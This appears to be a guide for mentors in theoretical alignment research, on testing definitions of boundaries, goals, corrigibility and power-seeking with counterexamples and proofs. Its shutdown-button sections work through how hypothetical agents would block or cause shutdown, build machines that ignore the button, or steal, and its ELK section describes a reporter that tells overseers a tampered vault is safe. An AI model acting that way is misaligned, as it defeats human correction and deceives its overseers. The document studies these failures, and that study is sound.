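### Ten minutes on boundaries

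*Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* describes 2022 workshops in which Wentworth took a group through most of these questions. The participants first read an essay by Andrew Critch, who argues that utility theory lacks a concept of an agent's boundary, roughly what separates it from its surroundings. One hope was that an AI system could be made safe by having it respect other people's boundaries. Groups of two or three then had about ten minutes to write a mathematical definition of a boundary that would serve Critch's purposes with as few assumptions as possible.

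Next, everyone worked on one group's definition, either making it more precise or looking for outright mistakes. The definition relied on a notion of power or control, so they had to try to define that too. Wentworth asked what the definition implied about a "boxed" AI, which acts on the world only through specified channels, and what would go wrong if people relied heavily on the definition. Nobody thought they had found a "True Name", Wentworth's term for a formulation that holds up however hard something optimises for it. Two days later the group asked what data structure would represent a boundary, and what could change without making any difference in the formalism.

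Suppose a group defines a boundary as a set of variables such that, once you know their values, learning about the inside gives you no further information about the outside. For a person, these might be the states of her skin and senses. But she eats and breathes, so the variables that make up the boundary have to change over time, and a fixed set can't describe it. The definition also gives a boundary to a sealed bottle of gas, and to a woman together with the chair she is sitting on. The most serious problem appears when a safety rule relies on the definition. A rule that lets an AI system affect her only through her senses still allows it to lie to her, because she hears the lie through her ears. If the rule also forbids influence through her ears, the system can't warn her aloud about a fire.

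Rohan had never thought of trying this kind of work, and found it quite manageable to come up with interesting ideas. That is some evidence that beginners can do it, though it doesn't show that their later definitions improved. Wentworth commented afterwards that many in the group had formalised an intuitive concept without conjecturing anything that followed from it. It is hard to find fault with a definition when nobody has derived anything from it, which is one reason mentors also ask for theorems.

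### A thermostat and a chess program

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance defines an agent as a system whose behaviour people can usefully predict by treating it as pursuing an objective. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes the causal definition mentioned earlier, on which an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects. A mentor can try both definitions on the same two machines.

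A chess program easily passes Dennett's test. Any player can predict that it will take an undefended queen, and nobody makes that prediction by tracing currents through the chips. With an old-fashioned thermostat, "it wants the room at 20 degrees" predicts well, but so does "the metal strip bends and closes the switch", which is hardly more complicated. Whether it is useful to say the thermostat wants something depends on whether the observer knows about the strip. Dennett accepted something like this and saw no sharp line between thermostats and people. But a test whose answer varies with how much the observer knows is awkward for a student who hopes to find out whether a network is dangerous.

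Kenton and colleagues want their definition of agency to exclude things that produce an outcome by accident. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is very good at stopping the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. To test whether a thermostat is an agent, they imagine changing the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would behave as before, so they do not count it as an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Likewise, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, which no longer changes.

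The test splits chess programs into two kinds. Suppose the rules change so that a player who is checkmated wins. A program that searches through possible moves, and reads the rules from a file, will start trying to get itself checkmated as soon as someone updates the file. A network that learned to choose moves without searching, and has since stopped learning, will keep delivering checkmate and losing. Before the change, the two programs might have played identical moves. The distinction is useful because only the first program can adapt to the new rules. But we can't apply the causal definition until we decide whether editing the file changed the world or the program.

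In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) similarly object that someone has to label by hand which variables describe mechanisms. They add that the definition gives only a yes-or-no result. Two of them had worked on *Discovering Agents*.

Whether something counts as a fault in a definition depends on what the definition is for. Kenton and colleagues wanted researchers to correctly diagram who is deciding what in a machine-learning system before analysing its safety, and an instruction to include the training process helps with that. But telling someone who is playing against the frozen network that it isn't an agent does little to help her predict whether it will beat her.

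### Every behaviour maximises something

Students often propose that a system has a goal if it maximises some utility function, meaning a rule that gives each outcome a number. Every system meets this definition. If a function gives 1 to the complete record of what a system did and 0 to every other possible record, the system has maximised that function. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) observes that one can credit a rock with the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. An even simpler function, familiar from research on inferring goals from behaviour, gives every outcome 0, which makes any behaviour optimal. The definition fails because it lets people choose the function after seeing the behaviour.

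MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a number, which measures how much better than chance one can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a given utility function. In their example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or its right, and it goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. They don't want to assume that only perfect agents have goals, so they imagine mice at every level of success, each behaving as randomly as that level allows, and pick the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one. Here it is the one that also succeeds with probability 0.8. They score its predictions by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened:

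0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Predicting with a fair coin scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The difference, 0.19, measures how goal-directed the mouse is towards the cheese. This measure is 0.69 for a mouse that always finds the cheese and 0 for one that moves at random.

The all-zero function no longer works as a trick. It ranks no action above any other, so it predicts that the system chooses at random, and every system scores 0 on it. The function that rewards one exact record is harder to rule out. If a mouse always does the same thing in the same situation, a function that rewards exactly those moves gives it the top score. Someone must therefore specify beforehand what the goal could be about, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese.

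A mentor can find further odd cases. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure reflects only that its behaviour is unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues noticed this, and mention that one could add a minus sign. A mouse that runs to where it believes the cheese is, but is wrong half the time, scores 0. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) deals with cases like this by also judging behaviour against what the agent believes. It adds that behavioural experiments can identify an agent's goal only under strong assumptions, including that the agent generalises perfectly to new environments, and that these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language model agents.

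*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well a model does on a task with how well it could have done by using its abilities fully. If random behaviour earns 2 points, full use of the model's abilities would earn 10 and the model actually earns 6, its goal-directedness is (6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.5. A weak model that uses its abilities fully can therefore have higher goal-directedness than a strong one that doesn't. A result above 1 shows that the experimenters misjudged the model's abilities, and a definition in words seldom reveals such mistakes by the people using it.

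*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives unintuitive results in pathological cases and cannot be computed in others. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any such measure only shows how well a formal model fits a system. That is true of the mouse's 0.19, but a student who fixes the model in advance can still guess the number and be wrong, which "maximises some utility function" did not allow.

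### The shutdown button

An AI system is corrigible if it does not resist being corrected or shut down. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set stronger requirements, under which the system should tolerate or help with correction, not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It should also remain correctable as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

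They study a small part of this that they can calculate with. An agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function for normal work, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. They want to combine the two into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
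2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it maximises U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 10, shutting down is worth 4, and the chance of a press is one half. An agent that leaves the button alone expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If it can cut the chance of a press to one in a hundred by lowering the value of its normal work to 9, it expects 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 4 = 8.95, so it blocks the button. If shutting down is worth 20 instead, the problem reverses, and the agent will give up some value to get the button pressed.

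Utility indifference, a technique due to their co-author Stuart Armstrong, adds a compensating term, f:

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁), if somebody does

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

Here a₁ is the agent's first action and E is the average the agent expects. The term makes a press worth exactly as much, on average, as no press. For an agent that leaves the button alone, f is 10 − 4 = 6, so it expects 10 either way and has no reason to block the button.

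| First action | U_N if no press | U_S if press | f | U if press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Block the button | 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Build machines that obey the button | 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Build machines that ignore the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The formula meets the first desideratum. Since f depends only on the first action, an agent that sees the button pressed can no longer change f, and does best by shutting down. But the formula fails the fourth desideratum completely. U_S includes a severe penalty for building machines that ignore the button, but f adds the whole penalty back, so the agent builds them to avoid the 1 point it would lose by building obedient ones.

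It also fails the second and third, although the first two rows of the table suggest that it meets them. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The coin has then landed heads in every case without a press, so the average value of those cases is 10, and the compensating term raises the value of a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm can't affect the coin. If an arm already exists that presses the button on heads, the agent will remove it, because the cases without a press are then all tails and worth 0. Soares and colleagues call this behaviour "managing the news".

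The formula meets the fifth desideratum only in a strange way, since the agent works as though nobody will ever press the button.

The desiderata stayed in use longer than the proposal. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) used the first four to test systems that learn what people value, and showed that such a system can fail all four if its programmers specify the possible reward functions incorrectly.

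### Preferences with gaps

If an agent is exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one, it will normally prefer the long life once that life is improved by even a penny, and then it has a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, traces this to an assumption that the agent's preferences are complete, and proposes dropping it. Incomplete preferences are quite ordinary. Someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No single utility scale can represent all three choices.

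The proposal is to train agents to prefer one "trajectory", or possible life, over another only when both are the same length. When the lengths differ, the agent chooses at random, however much better one life is. Developers train this by giving the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and by hiding from it which lengths it chose before.

Thornley argues that the agent won't choose at random whether to resist shutdown. A competent agent in the real world never regards any trajectory length as impossible, so resisting and not resisting are both gambles over the same lengths. The agent also won't give anything up to shift the odds between outcomes when it has no preference between them, just as someone with no favourite flavour wouldn't bribe an ice-cream seller to rig the wheel that picks one. Thornley calls the resulting property neutrality.

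Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip and then has a 10 per cent chance of surviving to make 2 more. If it resists, it gives up the first paperclip but has a 90 per cent chance of surviving to make 2. An ordinary maximiser expects 1.2 paperclips from allowing shutdown and 1.8 from resisting, so it resists. A neutral agent compares lives of the same length. Allowing shutdown yields more paperclips in both a short life (1 against 0) and a long one (3 against 2), so the neutral agent allows it, even though its goal is bad.

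Thornley's proposal improves on utility indifference because a neutral agent acts as if it cannot change its chance of being shut down, instead of acting as if that chance were zero. Its task is also easier, since it aims only at agents that people can shut down and leaves aside the rest of corrigibility. Thornley argues that copying itself is the easiest way for an agent to make more agents, and that the copies will be neutral too. That may well be true, but the fourth desideratum requires the agent to have an incentive to ensure that any agents it builds can also be shut down.

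The problem of managing the news also recurs. In Thornley's version, the agent can build a robot in advance that will resist shutdown only if good news arrives. The robot leaves the average value of a short life at $2 and raises that of a long one from $2.50 to about $3.33, so a neutral agent builds it if it costs nothing. Thornley replies that robots do cost something, and shows that the agent declines to build one at $1. By the same arithmetic, if both lengths count equally, the agent would still build any robot that cost less than about 42 cents. Thornley also replies that the cheapest method will probably be obvious, and that people will notice it in time to shut the agent down.

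A neutral agent can also be reckless. It may have to choose between working honestly for $1, with a 99 per cent chance of surviving to earn another $100, and stealing $2, with a 1 per cent chance of surviving to earn that $100. On average, working brings in $100 and stealing $3. But the agent steals, because stealing brings in a dollar more than working whether its life is short or long. Thornley accepts this as a drawback and points out that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law.

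Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that such drawbacks amount to a high "safety tax", meaning performance given up for safety. He criticises a 2026 study in which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button gives the agent more time. Their measure of usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a life of that length. Suppose a short life offers 1 coin and a long one 100. A neutral agent that picks each length half the time and collects every available coin averages 50.5 coins, yet it gets the same maximum usefulness score as an agent that always presses the button and collects 100. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he is better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that people are jailed for not paying.

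The objection is correct about the measure, which Cullen and colleagues had themselves noted departs from what people ordinarily mean by usefulness, but it is less damaging to the proposal. Thornley offers neutrality as a third line of defence, for agents that people have failed to align and failed to make averse to resisting shutdown. Whether its drawbacks are worth accepting depends on whether one expects those failures. Thorstad isn't convinced by the existing arguments for expecting them, and compares a well-behaved agent to a dog that would like to eat something it found on a walk but drops it when told to. This comparison assumes an agent that cares what people ask of it, whereas neutrality is meant for agents that may not.

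Thorstad also changes the problem by dropping the requirement that an agent should not cause its own shutdown, since an agent about to do terrible harm perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. Soares and colleagues included the requirement because an agent that wants to be shut down might do something alarming on purpose. Both concerns are reasonable, but a student who copies out either list of requirements without asking what it is for will not see that the two concerns conflict.

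### Learning from a definition that failed

Soares and colleagues wrote that their attempts would "fail in enlightening ways", and the case of the machines is an example. An agent that behaves exactly like a maximiser of U_N until someone presses the button must take the extra point for disobedient machines, because a real maximiser of U_N would take it. The fourth and fifth desiderata therefore conflict, and no adjustment to f can reconcile them while keeping this behaviour. A student who remembers only that utility indifference "has a problem with subagents" will probably try to adjust f. Thornley made progress by asking which assumption the earlier negative results shared.

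It therefore helps to write down each failed definition, the case that broke it and the clause responsible. Adding a minus sign fixes the definition for the mouse that flees the cheese, but the machines show that the idea of compensation is itself at fault, so a different approach is needed. A mentor who only supplies counterexamples leaves the student to work out which kind of failure each one reveals, and beginners are bad at this.

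This kind of criticism can arguably be taken too far. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, Wentworth says that finding the right formulation should usually be the central focus of a project. Adam Shimi commented that there isn't always a right one, and warned that researchers who fall in love with a neat formulation stop seeing the parts of the phenomenon it misses. Wentworth answered that when no formulation is right, the concepts were usually confused to begin with. Another reader wanted people to be allowed to ask why anyone believes a simple formalisation is possible in a given domain.

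Wentworth's answer may be true and still be a poor reason to give up a concept. Biologists often define a species as a group whose members can breed with one another. This definition doesn't work for bacteria, which reproduce by dividing, but people who study birds have used it for generations. Ornithology would have been worse off if a supervisor had rejected the definition because it fails for bacteria.

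How strict a mentor should be depends on how the definition will be used. If the student who wanted to define "goal" only needs it to sort examples and talk to colleagues, he can keep his amended version, with a note that it doesn't distinguish an ant from its colony. If someone is going to train a network against the definition, the mentor should keep looking for exceptions, because training also acts as a search for them.

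## Proofs and formalisation as feedback

A definition that holds up under a mentor's questions may still be useless because nothing interesting follows from it. Researchers usually find this out by trying to prove something with the definition, and a failed proof is the closest thing theoretical alignment research has to a failed experiment. A careful student can find a gap in the argument without help, and the gap remains even if the mentor approves of the argument.

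A proof shows that a conclusion follows from certain definitions and assumptions, but not that these describe what the student was worried about. For example, the arithmetic behind utility indifference was correct, but the agent still had a reason to get its own shutdown button pressed.

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013), 109 research-active mathematicians judged a purported proof in undergraduate calculus and disagreed substantially about whether it was valid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

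A later study by Weber and Czocher (2019), *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, makes this less alarming. They showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians. The mathematicians largely agreed about typical proofs but disagreed about one argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer. They also knew that colleagues might not share their view of these unusual ones. So a mentor's verdict on a proof by standard steps is strong evidence, but a student whose proof depends on a diagram should get a second opinion, preferably from someone with different training.

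### From a party to a conjecture

Students first need something to prove. In Wentworth's conjecture workshop, which he describes in *MATS Models*, a pair turns an intuition into a formal claim. One person has the intuition, and the other facilitates.

They start with a story. In Wentworth's example, he is planning a small party and wants ten people in one room. If each of them could do any of k things that night, there are k¹⁰ combinations, and he wants one in particular. Whenever he says something abstract, the facilitator asks what it corresponds to physically.

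He then claims that all ten invitations in the story must give the same time and place, because the party fails if half of them differ. The general version is that a system can steer part of the world into a small set of states only if its actions consistently "point in the same direction". The facilitator has him repeat this slowly, names each important thing in it and asks what kind of object it is. He has to choose whether a direction is, for example, a place, a ranking of outcomes or a probability distribution.

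Wentworth chooses a distribution, P′, that describes how the world looks when the party succeeds. An action scores well on E[log P′(X)] if it tends to lead to states X that are likely under P′. Sending an invitation to the right address scores higher than sending it to the wrong one. His formal claim is that many of his actions must score near the top.

Finally, the pair "wiggle" the example, as a geometry student might imagine moving a diagram to see which parts are fixed. They change whatever the formula leaves free and check whether the story leaves it free too. The colour of the invitations can change in both the formula and the story. If the formula also let half the guests receive a different address, it would be wrong. They take anything still vague back to the storytelling stage.

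Many in the autumn 2022 group stopped at an operational definition and derived nothing from it, and Wentworth blamed his own teaching. In a comment on *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, he wrote that he should have stressed much more that a conjecture needs some properties that it assumes and others that it derives from them. He had run the workshop before with people chosen differently, who had needed different help. Lacking a suitable conjecture, Rohan practised on a statement that didn't really make sense.

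The party example may not have helped. It ends with a conclusion about the host's actions but leaves out the assumptions about the guests that the conclusion requires.

### Two guests and a group chat

Suppose a student tries to supply the missing assumptions by saying that each guest, without an invitation, turns up at the house with probability 1/4, independently of the others, and that an invitation affects only one guest. Without invitations, all ten turn up with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. Each invitation can multiply that chance by at most 4, so after k helpful invitations it is at most 4ᵏ × 4⁻¹⁰. With five invitations it is at most 1 in 1,024, which agrees with Wentworth's remark about sending half the guests elsewhere. To reach an even chance, all ten guests must be invited.

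The same argument works for any outcome. If its probability is p to begin with, and no action can multiply that probability by more than c, then reaching probability q takes at least

log(q/p) / log(c)

helpful actions. For the party this is log(½ × 4¹⁰) / log 4 = 9.5, so ten.

She now has a claim with assumptions, a conclusion and a one-line proof. Before relying on it, she tries to break it in the smallest case she can think of, with two guests and a starting probability of 1/16.

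Ben is contrary and comes to the house only if the host invites him somewhere else. The host therefore has to send two different invitations, so helpful actions don't have to look alike. Her theorem still holds because it is only about the number of helpful actions.

Next she imagines that both guests read the same group chat. One message brings them both, raising the chance from 1/16 to 1 in a single step. This violates her assumption about c and also refutes the general intuition she started from. Steering the world takes many coordinated actions only where each action can do little. This was hard to see in the original story because the host wrote to people one at a time.

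Then she supposes that each guest will come only if both are invited. The first invitation doesn't change the chance, and the second multiplies it by 16. Her assumption fails again, but this time the host does need two actions, so the assumption is stronger than necessary.

She could have done all of this without a mentor and before she had any proof. A failed attempt at a disproof also helps, because the reason it failed is often the first step of a proof.

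But she wanted a theorem about agents. Ten separate road closures, one near each guest's home, could happen to leave the host's house as the only place each guest can reach. Nobody planned the closures, yet they meet her assumptions as well as the invitations do. The proof is sound, so checking it will never show her that the theorem is no longer about agents. She may notice this when she varies the example, and if she doesn't, her mentor has to point it out.

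### A criterion people accepted

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, shows how much a proof can settle. The paper presents a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and informally lists properties those probabilities should have when the reasoner has limited time. It turns one of these properties into a formal criterion, gives a computable algorithm that meets it, and proves that formal versions of ten others follow from the criterion.

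*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the criterion by analogy with a stock market. Each statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probability is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Roughly, the reasoner meets the criterion if no trader who computes efficiently and can lose only a limited amount can make unlimited profits by trading with it.

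Suppose the reasoner prices a statement and its negation at 40 cents each. A trader buys both for 80 cents and is certain to collect a dollar. If the reasoner kept making this mistake, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so a reasoner that meets the criterion must eventually stop. Consistency between a statement and its negation therefore follows from the criterion, although the criterion doesn't mention it. Garrabrant and colleagues derive other properties similarly, including a strong form of trust in one's own reasoning.

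Few people disputed that this was an achievement. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy, which had doubted the value of MIRI's research, cited a very positive outside review of logical induction as one reason for giving MIRI a much larger grant. It also wrote that, on balance, its advisers' arguments left it still sceptical of the research's value. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and the theorems don't show that anyone needs it to align an AI system.

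Listing the informal goals before stating the criterion is worth copying, because it lets a reader check each theorem against the goal that motivated it. A student can write such a list in an afternoon, before committing to a definition, and then check how much of the list the definition satisfies.

### Theorems that people accepted and still argued over

Bostrom's argument about shutdown applies to almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Alex Turner and colleagues, 2019) defines "almost any" precisely and proves a version of the claim.

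A small case shows how the proof works. An agent can switch itself off, which is one final state, or stay on and then choose among three others. If each of the four states gets a random reward from the same distribution, each has a 1/4 chance of being the best, so staying on is optimal for three quarters of the possible reward functions. Swapping rewards leads to the same result. If being off has the highest reward, exchanging that reward with the reward of any of the other three states gives a reward function that favours staying on. The general theorems use symmetries of this kind to show that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

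One can accept the proofs and still doubt that they tell us much about trained AI systems, because such systems aren't optimal. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treats optimal policies as "a reasonable formalization" of highly intelligent agents, then tries to extend the theory to learned policies. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* already has an appendix on imperfect agents, in which an agent that can find only three of five final states gets the best of three random rewards instead of the best of five. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that is 0.75 on average instead of about 0.83. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later proved that the tendency to seek power extends to many non-optimal decision-makers that can be redirected to different goals by changing a parameter.

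A more serious doubt is whether trained policies optimise reward at all. Turner came to argue that they do not, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts. Training uses reward to adjust a network, which leaves open what the finished network pursues, if anything. If Turner is right, the share of reward functions that favour staying on is weak evidence of the share of networks that will. *The Veto Variable* relies on the theorems for its argument, but grants that Turner's caution applies to them and that it is still unknown whether today's most capable systems represent shutdown as a loss. Treating rewards as random is also doubtful, since developers choose a reward for a purpose.

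The two theories fared differently because people wanted different things from them. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a criterion and an algorithm that met it, and they proved that their algorithm did. Turner's theorems were supposed to be evidence about machines that nobody had built yet, so the link between optimal policies and trained networks mattered more than anything in the proofs.

A mentor can teach students to look for such a link. *Alignment research exercises*, a list of problems for newcomers, asks them to rederive proofs from several papers. For some of these, it also asks them to explain what the proofs assume about the agents' optimality and how that assumption might fail in practice. The exercise has the list's top difficulty rating. In a 2026 course on alignment theory, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson assigned the power-seeking theorems together with Stephen Omohundro's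 informal 2008 essay on the same idea (Aaronson, 2026, *Podcast about the Topic*). This is a good pairing because students can see what the mathematics added and what it left out.

### How early to write mathematics

Researchers who practise deconfusion disagree about when to start formalising. One side warns that the prestige of formal work tempts people to write mathematics before they know what they mean, or when a clear explanation in words would be enough. The definition then misses the intended idea, and proving a theorem about that definition makes it harder to give up.

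The other side replies that a fully clarified concept will have a natural formalisation, and that anyone who reads the formalisation will recognise the concept in it. Trying to write one, or to write a computer program that has the property in question, therefore tests whether the researcher understands the idea as well as they think. On this view, good research will produce many formalisms that look premature, and these will have served as tests of understanding even if nobody uses them.

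Much of this disagreement is only apparent. The first side can accept that a fully clarified concept can be written as mathematics and still hold that a partly clarified one is useful in the meantime. The claim about natural formalisations is also hard to refute, because if a concept can't be formalised, one can always say that it wasn't clear yet.

A mentor has to decide how much time to risk on formalising an idea. The student with the delivery routes and the moths needed only an hour to find out what her formula for optimisation was missing. A student who spends six weeks of a ten-week programme proving lemmas about a definition will be very reluctant to hear that it is the wrong one. It seems sensible to formalise early and roughly, knowing that the result will probably be discarded, and to prove long theorems only about definitions that have already survived some use.

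### When a machine writes the proof

AI systems have made proofs much easier to produce. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, less than four hours apart. The question dates from the late 1970s. For a table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers work out large determinants quickly, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the change of sign makes the permanent much harder to compute. If only additions and multiplications are allowed, the number of steps it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

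Claude's paper is 70 pages long and comes with 73,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. But *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元, points out that Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper, so people have to compare them.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. A standard theorem holds that every continuous function on a compact set (on the number line, a set that is closed and bounded) reaches a maximum. If the Lean version omits the condition that the set is not empty, it is false, because an empty set has no point where the function could reach a maximum. Another version reverses the order of "there is" and "for every", so it states only that for every point y there is some point x where the function is at least as large as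 at y. This is trivially true, since x can be y. Lean accepts both of these, like the correct version, as well-formed statements. A prover would prove the trivial one at once, and a student might believe that he had proved the real theorem.

An easy proof can therefore be a warning that the formal statement doesn't say what was intended. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, in which contributors have corrected 291 that did not match their intended meaning. AI provers regularly try to prove and disprove the statements, and when people inspect the results, they mostly find mistakes in the statements. More than a third of the collection consists of small supporting facts, most of which test that a definition behaves as expected. A student of agent foundations could use the same procedure by writing down five statements that should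 be true under their definition of "goal" and five that should be false, then having a prover try to prove and disprove all ten overnight.

He would learn less about his own reasoning. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, with a bad proof that factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. When asked to put the argument into Lean, the model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A student who got this result would know that the theorem was true but might never learn that his own argument for it was wrong.

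A mentor can catch this by asking for an explanation. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a new graduate student in 1985 checking every step of a difficult manuscript. When he began to present the details, his adviser, Michael Sipser, stopped him and asked for the intuition, and Fortnow writes that he "had nothing."

Reports of AI provers settling questions in agent foundations are hard to find, probably because few of the field's questions are in a form a prover can use. Aaronson runs his course like a humanities seminar because alignment has no standard textbook and no accepted body of mathematical theory. By contrast, mathematicians had already stated the 372 open problems whose solutions OpenAI released in October 2026. Even so, its system had solved under 10 per cent of the problems it was given, according to Computational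 Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). A researcher could ask a prover whether any compensating term meets all five desiderata for the shutdown button, but would first have to express "has no incentive to" mathematically. Soares and colleagues' coin-toss example shows how much depends on getting that right.

### What is left for the mentor

If proofs are easy to produce, a natural conclusion is that the mentor's scarce contribution becomes choosing definitions and questions. The mathematics educator Grant Sanderson offers some support for this in *If math is more than proof* (2026). He wants academic credit for "motivated explanations", which make clear why a theorem is the right one to pose as well as why it is true, and he admits that no equivalent of Lean will ever check them. The VP ≠ VNP result also fits this conclusion. Fortnow had to explain that it leaves P versus NP far from solved,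 because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, and a student could not have learned that from the proof alone.

This changes conceptual work less than it might seem. The student who wanted to define "goal" needed to know what the definition was for, and he still does. He never depended on his mentor for proofs. Provers may even take over part of the work on definitions, because a bad definition's flaws often show in its consequences, and a student can now see many more of those consequences in a week.

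A mentor's judgment can be scarce and still be poor. For years a prominent programme for separating the permanent from the determinant relied on algebraic geometry and representation theory, and a supervisor could reasonably have told students to learn both. Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, was similarly surprised. In October 2026 OpenAI showed that a computer can multiply two n-by-n matrices in roughly n^2.25 steps. Gasarch expected that someone would either improve on 2.25 or fail to, and writes in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it optimal. OpenAI did so the following month. Both cases come from a field with exact statements and decades of feedback, and a mentor in agent foundations has less to judge by.

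Using a prover may also affect how people learn to choose definitions. The student with the party learned what role her assumption played because she looked for the group chat herself. If a prover had given her the finished inequality, she would have had a better theorem but probably understood it less well. Nobody seems to have tested this on theory students. Until someone does, a cautious mentor might have them prove the small lemmas by hand and use the prover to check what else a definition implies.

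## Testing proposals with counterexamples

Few proposals for training a safe AI system are stated exactly enough for a theorem prover to work on, but a student can still test one by looking for a case in which it would fail. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turns this into a game. A builder proposes a way to train a system, and a breaker describes a situation in which the trained system would behave badly. Every round uses the same example.

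### The diamond and the camera

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault with so many sensors and moving parts that nobody can follow everything it does. The owner watches through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the latest footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then carries out actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

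The footage can look just as good if a thief has tampered with the camera. But a predictor that can foresee what a tampered camera will show must somehow represent the tampering. The owner therefore adds a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the reporter so that its answers match what the predictor represents.

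The builder first trains the reporter on easy cases, where people can be certain what happened, and hopes it will answer hard questions honestly too.

The breaker replies with a test case in which the predictor uses a huge Bayesian network and the people who label the training data use a different one. The builder wants a reporter that translates facts from the predictor's network into the human one, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator. Training might instead produce what they call the human simulator, which infers from the predicted footage alone what a person watching it would believe. People are right about the easy cases used in training, so both reporters answer every training question correctly, and nothing in the data favours the translator. When a thief fools the camera, the simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

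The builder needs labels from someone who knows more than the camera shows, so a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool a colleague who is watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the colleague checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the colleague's answers gets this training question wrong, while the translator gets it right.

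But a reporter could simulate a more careful person who checks all 100, and it would do as well in training as the translator. This reporter would still miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

The builder then has AI assistants teach people the missing science. The breaker grants that the assistants are honest but objects that they might take too much computation. Christiano and colleagues want a method that takes only slightly more computation than training the unsafe system, and assistants that can explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more. Assistants that stay within that limit will leave some of the predictor's knowledge unexplained, and a reporter that simulates the best-informed people will miss any tampering that depends on it.

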